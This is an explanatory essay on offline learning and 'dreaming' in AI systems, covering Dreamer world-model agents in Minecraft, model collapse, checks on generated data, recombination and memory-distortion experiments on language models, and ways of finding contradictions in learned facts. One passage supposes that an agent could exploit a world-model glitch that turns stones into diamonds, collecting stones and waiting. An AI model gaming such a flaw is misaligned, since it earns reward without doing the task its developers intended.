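An agent that lacks a complete set of rules can try to learn how its surroundings behave. The Dreamer agents learn a world model and then practise inside it. Their best-known test is Minecraft, a video game in which players gather wood, stone and iron to make the tools they need to mine diamonds. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to do this.

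Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Every trained copy did so within 100 million steps. Dreamer 3 kept playing the real game as it learned, so new experience could correct its world model.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never plays the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It first learns to predict the next video frames from the earlier ones and the player's actions. Then it learns to imitate the players and to recognise when they have completed a task, such as making a pickaxe.

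In the third phase, Dreamer 4 practises in imagination. It starts from a recorded moment and chooses its own actions, while the world model, which stays fixed during this phase, generates what would follow. The part that learned to recognise completed tasks now supplies the rewards, and another part estimates the rewards still to come. Training makes an action more likely if the imagined situation in which it was taken turns out better than expected, and less likely if it turns out worse.

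Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of games and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, but found diamonds in only about seven games (0.7 percent). An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which had learned from far more data but only imitated the recorded players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games.

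Comparing Dreamer 4 with itself before the third phase is more revealing. Practice in imagination made it succeed more often and reach each item faster. Both versions had the same recordings, so the improvement came from computation, as we would expect from the reply to the information-theory objection. Imitation had not extracted all the evidence in the recordings about which actions work. But the practised version had extra training, and the comparison doesn't show whether the same compute would have helped as much if used elsewhere.

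A person who tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. If the model occasionally turned stones into diamonds, an agent trained in it could learn to collect stones and wait. Hafner and colleagues take two precautions that should limit such errors. They train the world model on ordinary play, because training it on selected successes would make its predictions too optimistic, and they penalise the agent for straying far from how people play.

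In another experiment, the researchers supplied videos of Minecraft's main world and its two other worlds, the Nether and the End, which look nothing like the main one. They recorded the players' actions only in the main world. The world model still predicted the effects of actions in the other two, with 76 percent of the improvement in picture accuracy that a full record of actions would have brought. It had combined actions from one world with scenes from another, without any examples of the two together. But when the researchers left out the videos of the Nether, the model generated poor pictures of it.

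### Model collapse

Generated experience can also make a system worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more generated data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues, among others, with showing in 2024 that such repeated training gradually removes rare cases and reduces variety.

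Rare cases can disappear by chance when one model learns from another's output. Suppose that one recipe in a thousand uses quinces, and that a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 recipes to train its successor. The chance that none of them uses quinces is 37 percent. If that happens and the successor learns only from those recipes, it may never write a quince recipe, and later models trained the same way can't recover what is missing.

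Small errors also build up. For example, suppose a model stores only the average weight of a bakery's loaves. It learns from 100 real loaves, whose weights have a standard deviation of 10 grams, so its average is typically off by 1 gram. It then generates 100 weights around that average, with the same spread, and the next model learns from those alone. Each generation adds a random error of about 1 gram, and after 100 generations the typical error is 10 grams.

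Now suppose that each model learns from all the loaves so far, real and invented. The new error in generation t is then divided by t, because the new loaves are only one batch among t. The typical error in grams becomes

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 1.3, however long the process continues.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when generated data replaces the original data, but not when it is added alongside. But according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that keeping the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Other studies found that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. Part of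 the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse. In the bakery example, keeping the real loaves stops the error from growing without limit, but the model still ends up slightly worse than the first one.

The error also never falls below 1 gram, because invented loaves carry no information about the bakery. Keeping the original data protects what a system already knows, but learning something new from generated material also requires a way to tell good material from bad.

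### What can check generated material

A checker can supply information that the model lacks. Suppose someone knows that the bakery's loaves average 800 grams and throws out every invented loaf more than 5 grams from that average. A model that had settled on 803 would move towards 800. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the checker's knowledge didn't come from the model's data. If the checker wrongly believed the average was 810, the same procedure would make the model worse.

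*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this trade-off in linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data. Whether checked data improve the next model depends on the checker's bias, how strict it is and how much data the model generates. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 finding that biased selection can speed up collapse, so a bad filter may be worse than none. But *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked selection worked much better than training on unchecked data and, in some settings, better than training on the full set of human-written data.

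Some checkers, such as those for mathematical proofs, are perfect. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, show that learning then has a different purpose. A system with such a checker could in principle find any solution by trying every possibility, so experience is valuable because it saves time. They start from an older result by Levin and Solomonoff, which limits how long a general problem solver needs:

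T_general ≤ 2^ℓ × T_best

T_best is the time taken by the best specialised method, and ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe that method. If the description takes 30 bits, the general solver may need about a billion times T_best. If reusable parts from earlier experience shorten the description to 10 bits, the factor drops to about a thousand. Tic-tac-toe and chess both fit this account, because their rules determine every answer and the difficulty is the amount of calculation.

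Achille and Soatto also argue that, with unlimited compute, a system could solve every checkable problem by brute force and learn nothing that would help with the next one. They therefore want to judge systems by how much they solve per unit of time or compute. By that standard, an offline phase is worthwhile if it saves more time or compute in later searches than it uses.

A model that judges its own output is a much weaker checker. It can catch slips, because checking a sum is often easier than producing it, but its judgments come from the same data as the output. If it has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it will probably approve any generated page that repeats it. Behrouz and colleagues' dreaming avoids this problem by using questions whose answers are already known.

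What a system can usefully generate during a sleep phase therefore depends on which checks it can run without new input. Suppose the assistant that runs a greenhouse considers opening the vents an hour earlier. Overnight, it can check its arithmetic and compare the plan with last year's temperature records. It cannot find out how a new variety of tomato will respond to the cold air, so it should store the idea as untested until someone tries it. The same applies to ideas that combine distant fields of science, though testing them may require a laboratory.

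## Experiments on recombining and distorting memories

Dreams recombine and distort memories. Both processes might be useful to a machine, and two studies from 2026 tried them on language models. Zahn, Evans and Eagleman trained models on text that links distant fields of knowledge. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou gave a model a distorted record of its day to remember.

### Training a model on links between fields

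Zahn and colleagues built two systems that share no code. The first fine-tunes a language model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each grid of weights. A number called the rank sets the size of the addition. For a 4,096-by-4,096 grid, an addition of rank 256 has about 2.1 million adjustable numbers, an eighth as many as the grid itself. Halving the rank to 128 halves the size of the addition.

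The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each model for the same number of steps, but gave only one version "dreams", which included text connecting research from different fields. Both versions then answered 326 new questions, and another language model marked the answers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, dreams made no clear difference at ranks 64 and 128. At rank 256 they raised the score by 5.64 points, or about 18 questions, and all five runs improved. Rank 512 gave a slightly higher average, but its three runs varied too much to rule out chance. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

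| Model | Parameters | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | +1.2 | +5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | – | +2.6 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | −2.2 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | +0.6 | −0.9 |

None of the results at rank 128 differs reliably from zero, and neither do the two largest models' results at rank 256. At rank 256, the method improved the smaller Qwen in all nine of its runs but made Mistral, a model of the same size, worse in all nine.

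The best evidence that the links themselves matter comes from a control with the same amount of text but random pairings, which raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by only 1.74 points. Another control is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. When the researchers substituted and inserted words at a rate of 50 percent, the average gain was still 5.52 points, though a model could hardly learn how two fields connect from text that garbled. The runs varied widely, and one lowered the score, so the high average may be luck.

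The main result is also fragile. The gain fell to 3.54 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers. Part of the gain came from the model getting stuck less often in repeated phrases, and cutting off the repetitions reduced the gain by a similar amount. The length of training mattered even more. The 5.64-point gain came from training for 141 steps, and the researchers found no reliable gain at rank 256 in any of five longer schedules, from 170 to 282 steps.

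The largest improvement was on GSM8K, a standard set of 1,319 school math word problems with fixed answers, so no judge was needed. Dreams raised the score by 14.5 points, although they contained no such problems. But models fine-tuned at rank 256 solved fewer problems than models fine-tuned at rank 128. The dreams may therefore have prevented some of the damage fine-tuning does to the model, rather than improved its reasoning.

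### Linking stored claims

The second system, Sapience, stores scientific findings as "knowledge objects", each a single claim with a subject, a relation, a value and a level of confidence. During replay, Claude Sonnet looks for mechanisms shared by claims from different fields. Sapience deliberately combines distant fields, whereas Gwern's daydreaming loop would pair ideas at random.

The system saves each link it finds as a new claim and multiplies the sources' confidence values to get the link's starting confidence. A link between a drug finding at 0.9 and a materials finding at 0.8 starts at 0.72. If the two findings were independent, that would be the chance that both are right, but it doesn't measure whether they share a mechanism.

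To check that the judge wasn't approving everything, the researchers scrambled the claims. The judge accepted the links for all five real pairs of fields, but for at most one of five random pairings. With so few pairs, the difference is only just significant, and it tests the judge more than it tests replay. Replay had no measurable advantage in a like-for-like comparison, where the judge approved 100 percent of the connections from replay, 100 percent of those from rehearsal within one field, and 93 percent of those the model found when given the claims in a prompt.

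Another control suggests that the judge was too generous. The judge rated 46.7 percent of the links between related fields as genuine, and 44.0 percent of the links between fields that were supposed to be unrelated. The rate fell to 8.9 percent only when the researchers chose subjects as far apart as medieval history and the motion of galaxies. A system that relied on this judge to decide what to remember would store many false analogies.

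For their most convincing test of Sapience, which needs no judge, Zahn and colleagues wrote questions that nobody can answer from a single note, such as how many different items appear across many sessions. A model that searched for the 12 most relevant notes answered 34.4 percent correctly. After an offline pass over the notes, it answered 52.2 percent correctly. Most of the improvement was in counting and spotting trends, where a search for 12 notes tends to miss some of the evidence.

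The researchers deliberately used a weak model in this test. Even with every note in its prompt, it answered only 45.6 percent of the questions correctly, because it couldn't add up what it had read. When they used real notes, a capable model and a good search method, the offline pass made no difference.

### Claims that the results don't support

Zahn and colleagues write in their abstract that Sapience finds new connections 85.7 percent of the time, 21 points above the baseline, but they retract this figure in a table at the end of the paper. The 85.7 percent came from models judging their own links, while the baseline came from a measure of how similar two texts are, so the two can't be meaningfully compared.

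They also conclude that both systems benefit from combining fields but not from rehearsing one field. In the language models, the evidence about rehearsal comes from rank 128, where combining fields didn't help either. At rank 256, the only single-field comparison used the same training data for both versions, so the difference had to be zero. A real test would give the rank 256 model an equal amount of dream text from a single field.

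Another claim is that the benefit depends on changing the weights, because putting the same kind of material in a prompt lowered the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 671 billion parameters, by 9.2 points. But when the researchers repeated the test with Kimi K2.6, the score rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance. Neither result shows whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama would have gained as much from reading the links in its prompt as from training on them.

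The claim about real discoveries rests on a ranking of possible links between fields, drawn from 50,000 papers. Of 37 known historical connections, 35 ranked in roughly the top 0.2 percent. This shows that a similarity measure can pick out famous connections after people have written about them. Zahn and colleagues say that a stricter test, which they haven't run, would use only claims from before a certain date to predict later discoveries.

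Zahn also appears to have a commercial interest in the symbolic system. An earlier paper, *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), recommends knowledge objects as a memory for language models and gives a contact address at CoreTx, which offers a memory service built on them. Customers open accounts on a site that shares the name Sapience. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing their retractions. But a single group designed and interpreted all these experiments, so the case for recombination needs independent replication.

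### The overfitted brain hypothesis

In *The Overfitted Brain*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2020) argues that the errors in dreams serve a purpose. One day's experience is a small and repetitive sample, so a brain that learned from it too closely would do badly in new situations. Hoel thinks dreams counter this by adding distorted experiences that the day didn't contain. This would explain why dreams contain so many errors, which would be odd if they combined memories only to find useful links.

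Fitting a curve to points on a graph shows how distortion could help. Suppose ten points lie near a smooth curve, each slightly off because of measurement error. A very flexible curve can pass through all ten, but it swings wildly between them and predicts new points badly. If we make many copies of each point, shift each copy slightly left or right, and fit the curve again, a curve that is steep near a point will miss most of that point's copies, so the best fit is smoother.

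The effect has a simple formula. If f is the curve, y the correct height at position x, and σ the typical size of the shift, the average squared error over many copies is approximately

(y − f(x))² + σ²f′(x)²

The first term is the ordinary error. The second grows with the steepness of the curve, f′(x), so noise penalizes steep curves. With shifts of about 0.1, a slope of 2 adds 0.04 to the error and a slope of 20 adds 4.

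Hoel compares dreams with two standard ways of training neural networks. Dropout randomly switches off part of the input during training, and dreams likewise contain little detail. In domain randomisation, engineers make a simulated world unrealistic in varied ways so that a robot doesn't depend on exactly how that world looks. He also points out that the surest way to make people dream about a task is to have them repeat it for hours, as in experiments with the game Tetris. On his account, the repetition makes the brain overfit, and the dreams counteract the overfitting.

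*REM refines and rescues memory representations*, a later review, likens Hoel's mechanism to Francis Crick's proposal that people dream to forget unimportant details. Hoel stresses that Crick's mechanism differs from his because it erases connections rather than adding noise.

He predicts that losing sleep should harm generalisation more than memorisation. When he wrote, no animal study had set out to separate the two. His human evidence includes the number puzzle with a hidden shortcut, but later experiments with it have given mixed results. He also cites the unfamiliar sequences in rats' replay, but rats also produce those while awake.

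His reason for a separate offline period applies only to animals. An animal that distorted its perception while awake might walk off a ledge, so it has to wait until it is asleep. A neural network faces no such danger during training, so developers can use dropout and noise without a sleep phase.

### Ten days of distorted memories

Zou tested the hypothesis on Claude Opus 5.5, keeping the model's weights fixed and giving it a memory made of text notes. Each night the model read the day's conversations and edited its notes, and the next morning it had only the notes. A simulated day contained 130,000 tokens, roughly what an American reads or hears in a day. Most of the text came from LongMemEval, a public collection of long chats with questions about what the user said. The notes could grow to 117,000 tokens after ten nights, about 9 percent of everything the model had seen.

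In some runs, a program corrupted between 5 and 40 percent of the messages before the model updated its notes. One kind of corruption introduced plausible false details, for example by changing a name or number in a message or replacing the whole message with one from an earlier day. The other kind replaced a message with a passage from *Moby-Dick* or scattered words from the novel through it. Eight conditions used corrupted messages, one used a nightly rewrite with uncorrupted messages, and one had no nightly rewrite. Zou ran each of the ten conditions on three different histories, for 30 runs in all.

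After the last night, the model answered 84 questions per history about things the user had said. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Messages corrupted | False details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 5 percent | 76 | 78 |
| 10 percent | 71 | 77 |
| 20 percent | 69 | 70 |
| 40 percent | 60 | 76 |

Without the nightly rewrite, the memory held only the most recent messages that fit, and the model answered 14 percent of the questions correctly. Random text had no consistent effect. False details lowered scores more as they became more common, especially on questions that needed facts from several conversations, where the score fell from 71 to 45 percent.

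The hypothesis is mainly about new situations, so each history also contained 12 facts that the model could only infer. For example, one user never had more than about 15 minutes at a time, but didn't state this as an instruction. They once asked how to repot a plant, and later mentioned that they had run out of time and left its roots exposed. At the end, a good assistant would split an unrelated job into short steps with safe places to stop.

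With clean notes, the model applied 19 of the 36 such facts across the three histories (53 percent) to an unfamiliar kind of task. In the eight corrupted conditions, it applied between 36 and 44 percent. These differences are within the variation between histories, so they don't show that distortion did harm. Distortion clearly didn't produce the benefit that Zou had expected, though a small benefit could have gone undetected with so few facts.

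### How false details overrode correct ones

The two kinds of corruption had different effects because the model detected only one of them. Zou inspected the notes from one run of each kind, at the 40 percent level. After nine nights of random text, the notes contained nothing from *Moby-Dick* and 112 remarks that some material was corrupted, although nobody had told the model that this could happen. After nine nights of false details, the notes contained one such remark.

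Many facts appeared in more than one message, but false details often led the model to a wrong answer even when another message had the right one. On questions with at least one intact message and at least one corrupted one, it answered 40 percent correctly when the corruption was false details, compared with 79 percent when it was random text and 75 percent after a clean rewrite.

The instructions for the rewrite may have contributed, because they told the model to keep the newer version when something had changed. If a user said in one message that her train left at 8:10, and a later, corrupted message gave the time as 8:40, a model following this rule would record 8:40. It had no way to detect that the timetable hadn't changed.

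Losing a fact can do less harm than storing a wrong one. When Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long, it could no longer answer 60 percent of the questions about them. Each time, it said it didn't have the information instead of making up an answer. In Zou's experiment, the model's notes contained a specific wrong answer, and nothing in them indicated that it was wrong.

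### Why this may not be a fair test

Zou doesn't think the result refutes the hypothesis. Hoel's hypothesis is about a learner that knows only what it has experienced, so it can't tell a dream from an ordinary day. Claude had been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first simulated day, and could recognize that a paragraph about whaling didn't belong in a chat about a wedding. Pretraining probably also accounted for much of its success on new tasks. Once it had noted that a user was always short of time, it could work out what that implied without further practice.

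The model may also have had little overfitting to correct. With clean notes, it applied 64 percent of the facts to tasks like those it had seen and 53 percent to different ones. An overfitted model should show a large gap between the two, but this 11-point gap is no bigger than the variation between histories.

The procedure also differs from the curve in important ways. Shifting a point sideways leaves its correct height unchanged, but a false detail changes the fact itself. The fit also averages over many copies, while the model was given only one version of each message. On Hoel's account, the brain learns from the real day before it gets the distorted version at night, whereas Zou's model wrote its lasting notes from the corrupted record alone. A closer test would let the model take notes on the real day and then show it several distorted versions.

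Zou plans to fine-tune a small open model each night on clean or corrupted days, so that it learns by updating its weights. A model trained from scratch on only those days would be an even better test, because it couldn't rely on other training data. Another possibility is to set the days in an invented world whose facts contradict common knowledge.

### Whether larger models need this less

Zahn and colleagues found that dreams helped a model with 8 billion parameters, but found no benefit in one with 70 billion. This could mean that larger models need dreams less, but there are other explanations. Their tests on the larger models couldn't reliably detect a gain of less than 5 points. The weight matrices in the 70-billion-parameter Llama are also twice as wide as those in the small Llama, so rank 256 adds the same proportion to each of them as rank 128 does in the small model. Dreams had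 no clear effect on the small model at rank 128, so the large one may have had too little room to learn from them.

The larger Llama did need dreams less in one respect, since it had almost no repetition to fix. After fine-tuning, it got stuck repeating itself in about 1 percent of its answers, compared with about 16 percent for the small Llama. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen got stuck about as often as the small Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

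Stronger models also seem to get more out of recombination. Zahn and colleagues gave three Claude models 15 problems that called for a new connection. According to the judge, Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, found none, Sonnet 4.6 found four, and Opus 4.7 found eight. If that holds up, a larger model might need dreams less to pass ordinary tests but make better use of them to find something new.

Zou used only one model, so the experiment can't show a trend. It does show that a very capable model did not benefit from distortion but depended heavily on ordinary consolidation, since the nightly rewrite raised its recall from 14 to 76 percent. That comparison favors the rewrite, because the alternative kept only the latest messages. A searchable archive of all ten days might have done as well. A weaker model might also have copied *Moby-Dick* into its notes, and random text would then have harmed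 it too.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of model size and replay on forgetting. They pretrained small models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned them on mathematical text. The larger models forgot less of their earlier training, but replay reduced forgetting much more than size did, and it helped models of every size they tried.

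Their method doesn't need the original training data. A frozen copy of the model writes text without any prompt, and fine-tuning then minimises

L = L_new + λL_replay

Here L_new is the loss on the new material. L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on the self-written text have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets how much this counts. Marek and colleagues used this method to teach a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a language for designing computer chips, and its scores on three tests of general knowledge barely fell. The frozen copy can write its text in advance, but the replay happens during ordinary fine-tuning, so the model never has to stop for a sleep phase.

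Spare capacity protected the larger models, and it depends on the amount of training as well as on size. A model with 6 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing its English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, the same design had no spare capacity, and even with replay it could learn more Spanish only by losing some English. Developers train some small commercial models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. A bigger model would need replay less only if its developers didn't use up the extra capacity with more pretraining.

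## How contradictions among learned facts are found and resolved

Replay helps a model retain old facts while it learns new ones, but it doesn't resolve contradictions between them. Whether models need an offline phase to do that depends on how many contradictions remain after ordinary training, and on whether larger models can detect them without help.

### Why contradictions survive training

Much of the text that models learn from contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) compared 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia with the rest of the encyclopedia. Their program flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 (3.3 percent of the sample) contradicted something elsewhere on the site. The true rate may be higher, because the program can miss contradictions. Many contradictions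 concern dates, such as a table that put the creation of a French dukedom in 1492 instead of 1515.

A model minimizes its prediction loss by keeping both sides of such a dispute. Suppose half of the documents date the dukedom to 1515 and half to 1492, and nothing in the surrounding text indicates which year is coming. A model that gives each year a probability of 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that gives 1515 a probability of 99 percent and 1492 a probability of 1 percent has an average loss of 2.31, even though 1515 is correct. If careful writers say 1515 and careless ones say 1492, the best predictor learns which kind of writer gives which date and still keeps both dates.

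In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59 percent of the two solutions' combined probability, where 50 percent would mean no preference. When the mistakes all followed one consistent false rule, the preference for the correct solution disappeared, even in models with 3 billion parameters, unless the rule affected only one step of each solution. Training therefore seems to filter out some errors because they are hard to predict, but a consistent falsehood can be as predictable as the truth. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

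A contradiction in the weights is also hard to detect from outside the model. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on pairs of biographies that gave the same invented person two different universities or employers. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, confidence in the answer rose through the first 40 layers, as it did in a model trained on only one biography. It fell in the last few layers, as the rival answer gained probability. The researchers found no part of the network dedicated to resolving such conflicts, and suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts. If so, the two facts can stay in the weights without affecting each other until a question calls up both.

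### What an offline check has to compare

Text memories are easier to inspect, but a system that compares entries only while answering requests leaves most pairs uncompared. If a memory holds 1,000 statements and a request retrieves 20 of them, the system can compare at most 190 of the 499,500 possible pairs during that request.

This doesn't yet show that the system needs a sleep phase. It could compare each new statement with everything already stored, which takes at most 999 comparisons and eventually covers every pair. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory that makes a similar check, but only against entries with related meanings. If it holds a project deadline of April 15 and the agent tries to add one of May 1, it prompts the agent for a decision before saving the new date.

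Other conflicts appear only when three statements are considered together. Suppose the memory records that Ana works only when the shop is open, that the shop is closed on Mondays, and that Ana worked last Monday. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A memory of 1,000 statements contains about 166 million triples, and the newest statement belongs to 498,501 of them. That is far too many to check while a user waits, so an offline phase has an advantage here.

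Even an offline phase cannot check every combination of statements for contradictions, so any method has to choose which ones to check. If checking one combination takes 100 tokens, at $1 per million tokens, checking 1,000 statements would cost about $50 for all the pairs and about $16,600 for all the triples. With 10,000 statements, the triples would cost about $17 million, and some conflicts involve four or more statements.

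One way to choose is to group statements by subject. *MindMemOS* (2026), from Huawei, describes a "dreaming" process that compares each recently added memory with others about the same person or thing. If 1,000 statements fell into 50 separate groups of 20, there would be only 57,000 triples to check. But this could miss the conflict about Ana. Two of the three statements mention her and two mention the shop, so no group would contain all three unless the system followed the link between Ana and the shop.

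A model could also read all 1,000 statements in one prompt, since they might take up only 20,000 tokens, but models become less accurate as lists get longer. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) collects results from a test in which a list contains conflicting versions of facts and the latest version is correct. When the list grew from 6,000 tokens to 262,000, GPT-4o's score fell from 92 to 60 percent on questions about a single fact and from 28 to 5 percent on questions that required several facts. The newer GPT-5-mini scored 78 and 28 percent on the longest list. Contradictions are only part of the reason for the low scores on the harder questions, since a model also has to chain the facts together correctly.

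Formal logic avoids the need to list combinations of statements. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, extracted the claims from a model's answers to related questions and used a solver to test whether they could all be true at once. If they couldn't, the system repaired the answers. On a benchmark of 390 cases, a consistency score rose from 0.56 to 0.94 without making individual answers less accurate. A solver would find the conflict about Ana without knowing in advance which three statements to compare, provided they had been translated into logic correctly.

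Ordinary language is often too imprecise for this, and automated judgments are still unreliable. On a test set of Wikipedia facts, Semnani and colleagues' program rated a contradicted fact as more suspicious than an uncontradicted one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Experienced editors who used it found 65 percent more inconsistencies in the same time, so it is already useful as an assistant. But people confirmed a contradiction in only about half of the facts it flagged in the random sample, so a system that rewrote all of them overnight would have changed almost as many sound facts as contradicted ones.

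### Hopfield's unlearning

The oldest method for cleaning up a memory offline, which doesn't involve comparing statements, comes from *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983). The paper studies a network in which each unit *i* has a value μᵢ of 1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network adds μᵢμⱼ to the connection Tᵢⱼ between every two units, which strengthens the link between units that agree. If the network later starts from part of a stored pattern, the units keep switching to match their inputs until the whole pattern reappears.

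The network can also settle into patterns it never stored. In the researchers' example, it has stored "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". The codes for white and black are opposites, so they cancel out and leave grey as the colour. Walter appears twice and Harold only once, so the network recalls a grey Walter.

To remove such blends, the researchers started the network from a random state, let it settle into some final state μᶠ, and changed each connection by

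ΔTᵢⱼ = −ε μᵢᶠ μⱼᶠ

where ε is a small number, 0.01 in their main example. This is the learning rule with its sign reversed. The states that the network falls into most easily come up most often, so they lose the most strength. In a network with 32 units and five memories, the easiest memory to reach at first attracted three times as many random starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and made the blends less common, but too much of it eventually destroys real memories. A later version in *Dreaming neural networks* (2018), which also reinforces the real memories, raised the network's capacity from about 0.14 patterns per unit to about 1.

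In the same issue of *Nature*, Crick and Mitchison (1983) proposed in *The function of dream sleep* that brains do something similar during REM sleep. In their account, the brain cuts itself off from most input and output, and the brain stem stimulates the cortex more or less at random. This sets off unwanted associations, which a reverse learning process then weakens.

Unlearning does not resolve contradictions. In the Walter example, the memories "Walter, white" and "Walter, black" conflict if he can have only one colour, but unlearning keeps both and removes the blend. It weakens a state according to how easily the network reaches it, regardless of whether the state is true.

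### Deductive Closure Training

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step method in which a language model checks its claims against their consequences.

1. Starting from a statement, the model writes others that would follow from it and others that would contradict it.
2. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true on its own.
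3. A program finds the most probable set of verdicts that is consistent. If the starting statement is true, everything that follows from it must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false.
4. The model trains on the result.

Suppose a model gives "whales are fish" a probability of 0.6. It also writes the implication "whales breathe through gills", which it gives 0.1, and the contradiction "whales are mammals", which it gives 0.9. If whales are fish, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.006. If whales are not fish, the most probable combination is that the implication is false and the contradiction true, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.324. The program therefore rejects "whales are fish", even though the model gave it 0.6. But multiplying the probabilities treats them as independent,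 so three rewordings of one mistaken belief would count as three pieces of evidence.

The researchers tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7 to 83.5 percent without any outside answers. Training only on starting statements that the model already considered likely gave 80.0 percent, and the 3.5-point difference is within the variation between runs. The clearest sign that the consistency check mattered is that accuracy was only 77.5 percent when the researchers trained on the implications and contradictions without it.

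They also gave the model 250 pairs of opposing claims, for example that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model called both claims true in 34.4 percent of pairs before training and 19.2 percent afterwards, or 12.0 percent if it had generated only contradictions. It still judged both claims correctly in only about half of the pairs.

The method also helped the model work out what followed from new facts. After learning ten new facts by ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 0.7 percent of questions about their consequences, compared with 30.0 percent after Deductive Closure Training. The advantage was smaller with 1,000 new facts, where the scores were 4.1 and 15.4 percent.

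The experiments went only one step from each starting statement, and the program checks each group of statements separately. The program could miss the conflict about Ana because nothing ensures that her work rule, the shop's hours and last Monday's shift are in the same group.

A consistency check also cannot detect a falsehood that is consistent. A related method, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), relabels examples until the labels predict one another and don't conflict, then trains the model on them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why such training can improve a model without outside labels. But in one of Krestnikov's experiments, altered Wikipedia paragraphs always said Japan instead of France and Tokyo instead of Paris. The models did not prefer the real versions, and a consistency check would have no basis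 for preferring them either.

### Whether scale removes the problem

To notice a contradiction, a model must be able to use a fact in more than one direction. Someone who knows that Lena's mother is Ruth will object to the claim that Ruth has no children. A language model may not, because it may be unable to recall a fact in the reverse of the order it learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The largest version named the right person 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. A version one five-hundredth of the size also failed almost completely on reversed questions, so size made no visible difference.

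Real facts showed a milder version of the problem. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. More text should help when it states a fact in both directions, but Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the failure persists even after trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They reduced the failure by also training models on reversed text.

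Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrity facts. The model answered nearly every reversed question correctly when all the facts were in its prompt, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning on them. The researchers then had a model write out inferences while the facts were in its prompt, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data brought the score close to the one achieved with the prompt. Writing out inferences before training is a form of offline processing, and it let the model use implications of the facts that it mostly could not use after ordinary fine-tuning.

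Supporters of scale can point to another of the group's results. Ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the invented facts formed a connected system, like a family tree of animal species. Other facts in the system could lead the model to the same answer. Real knowledge is more connected than a list of unrelated celebrities, so a model trained on much more of it may fail less often on reversals.

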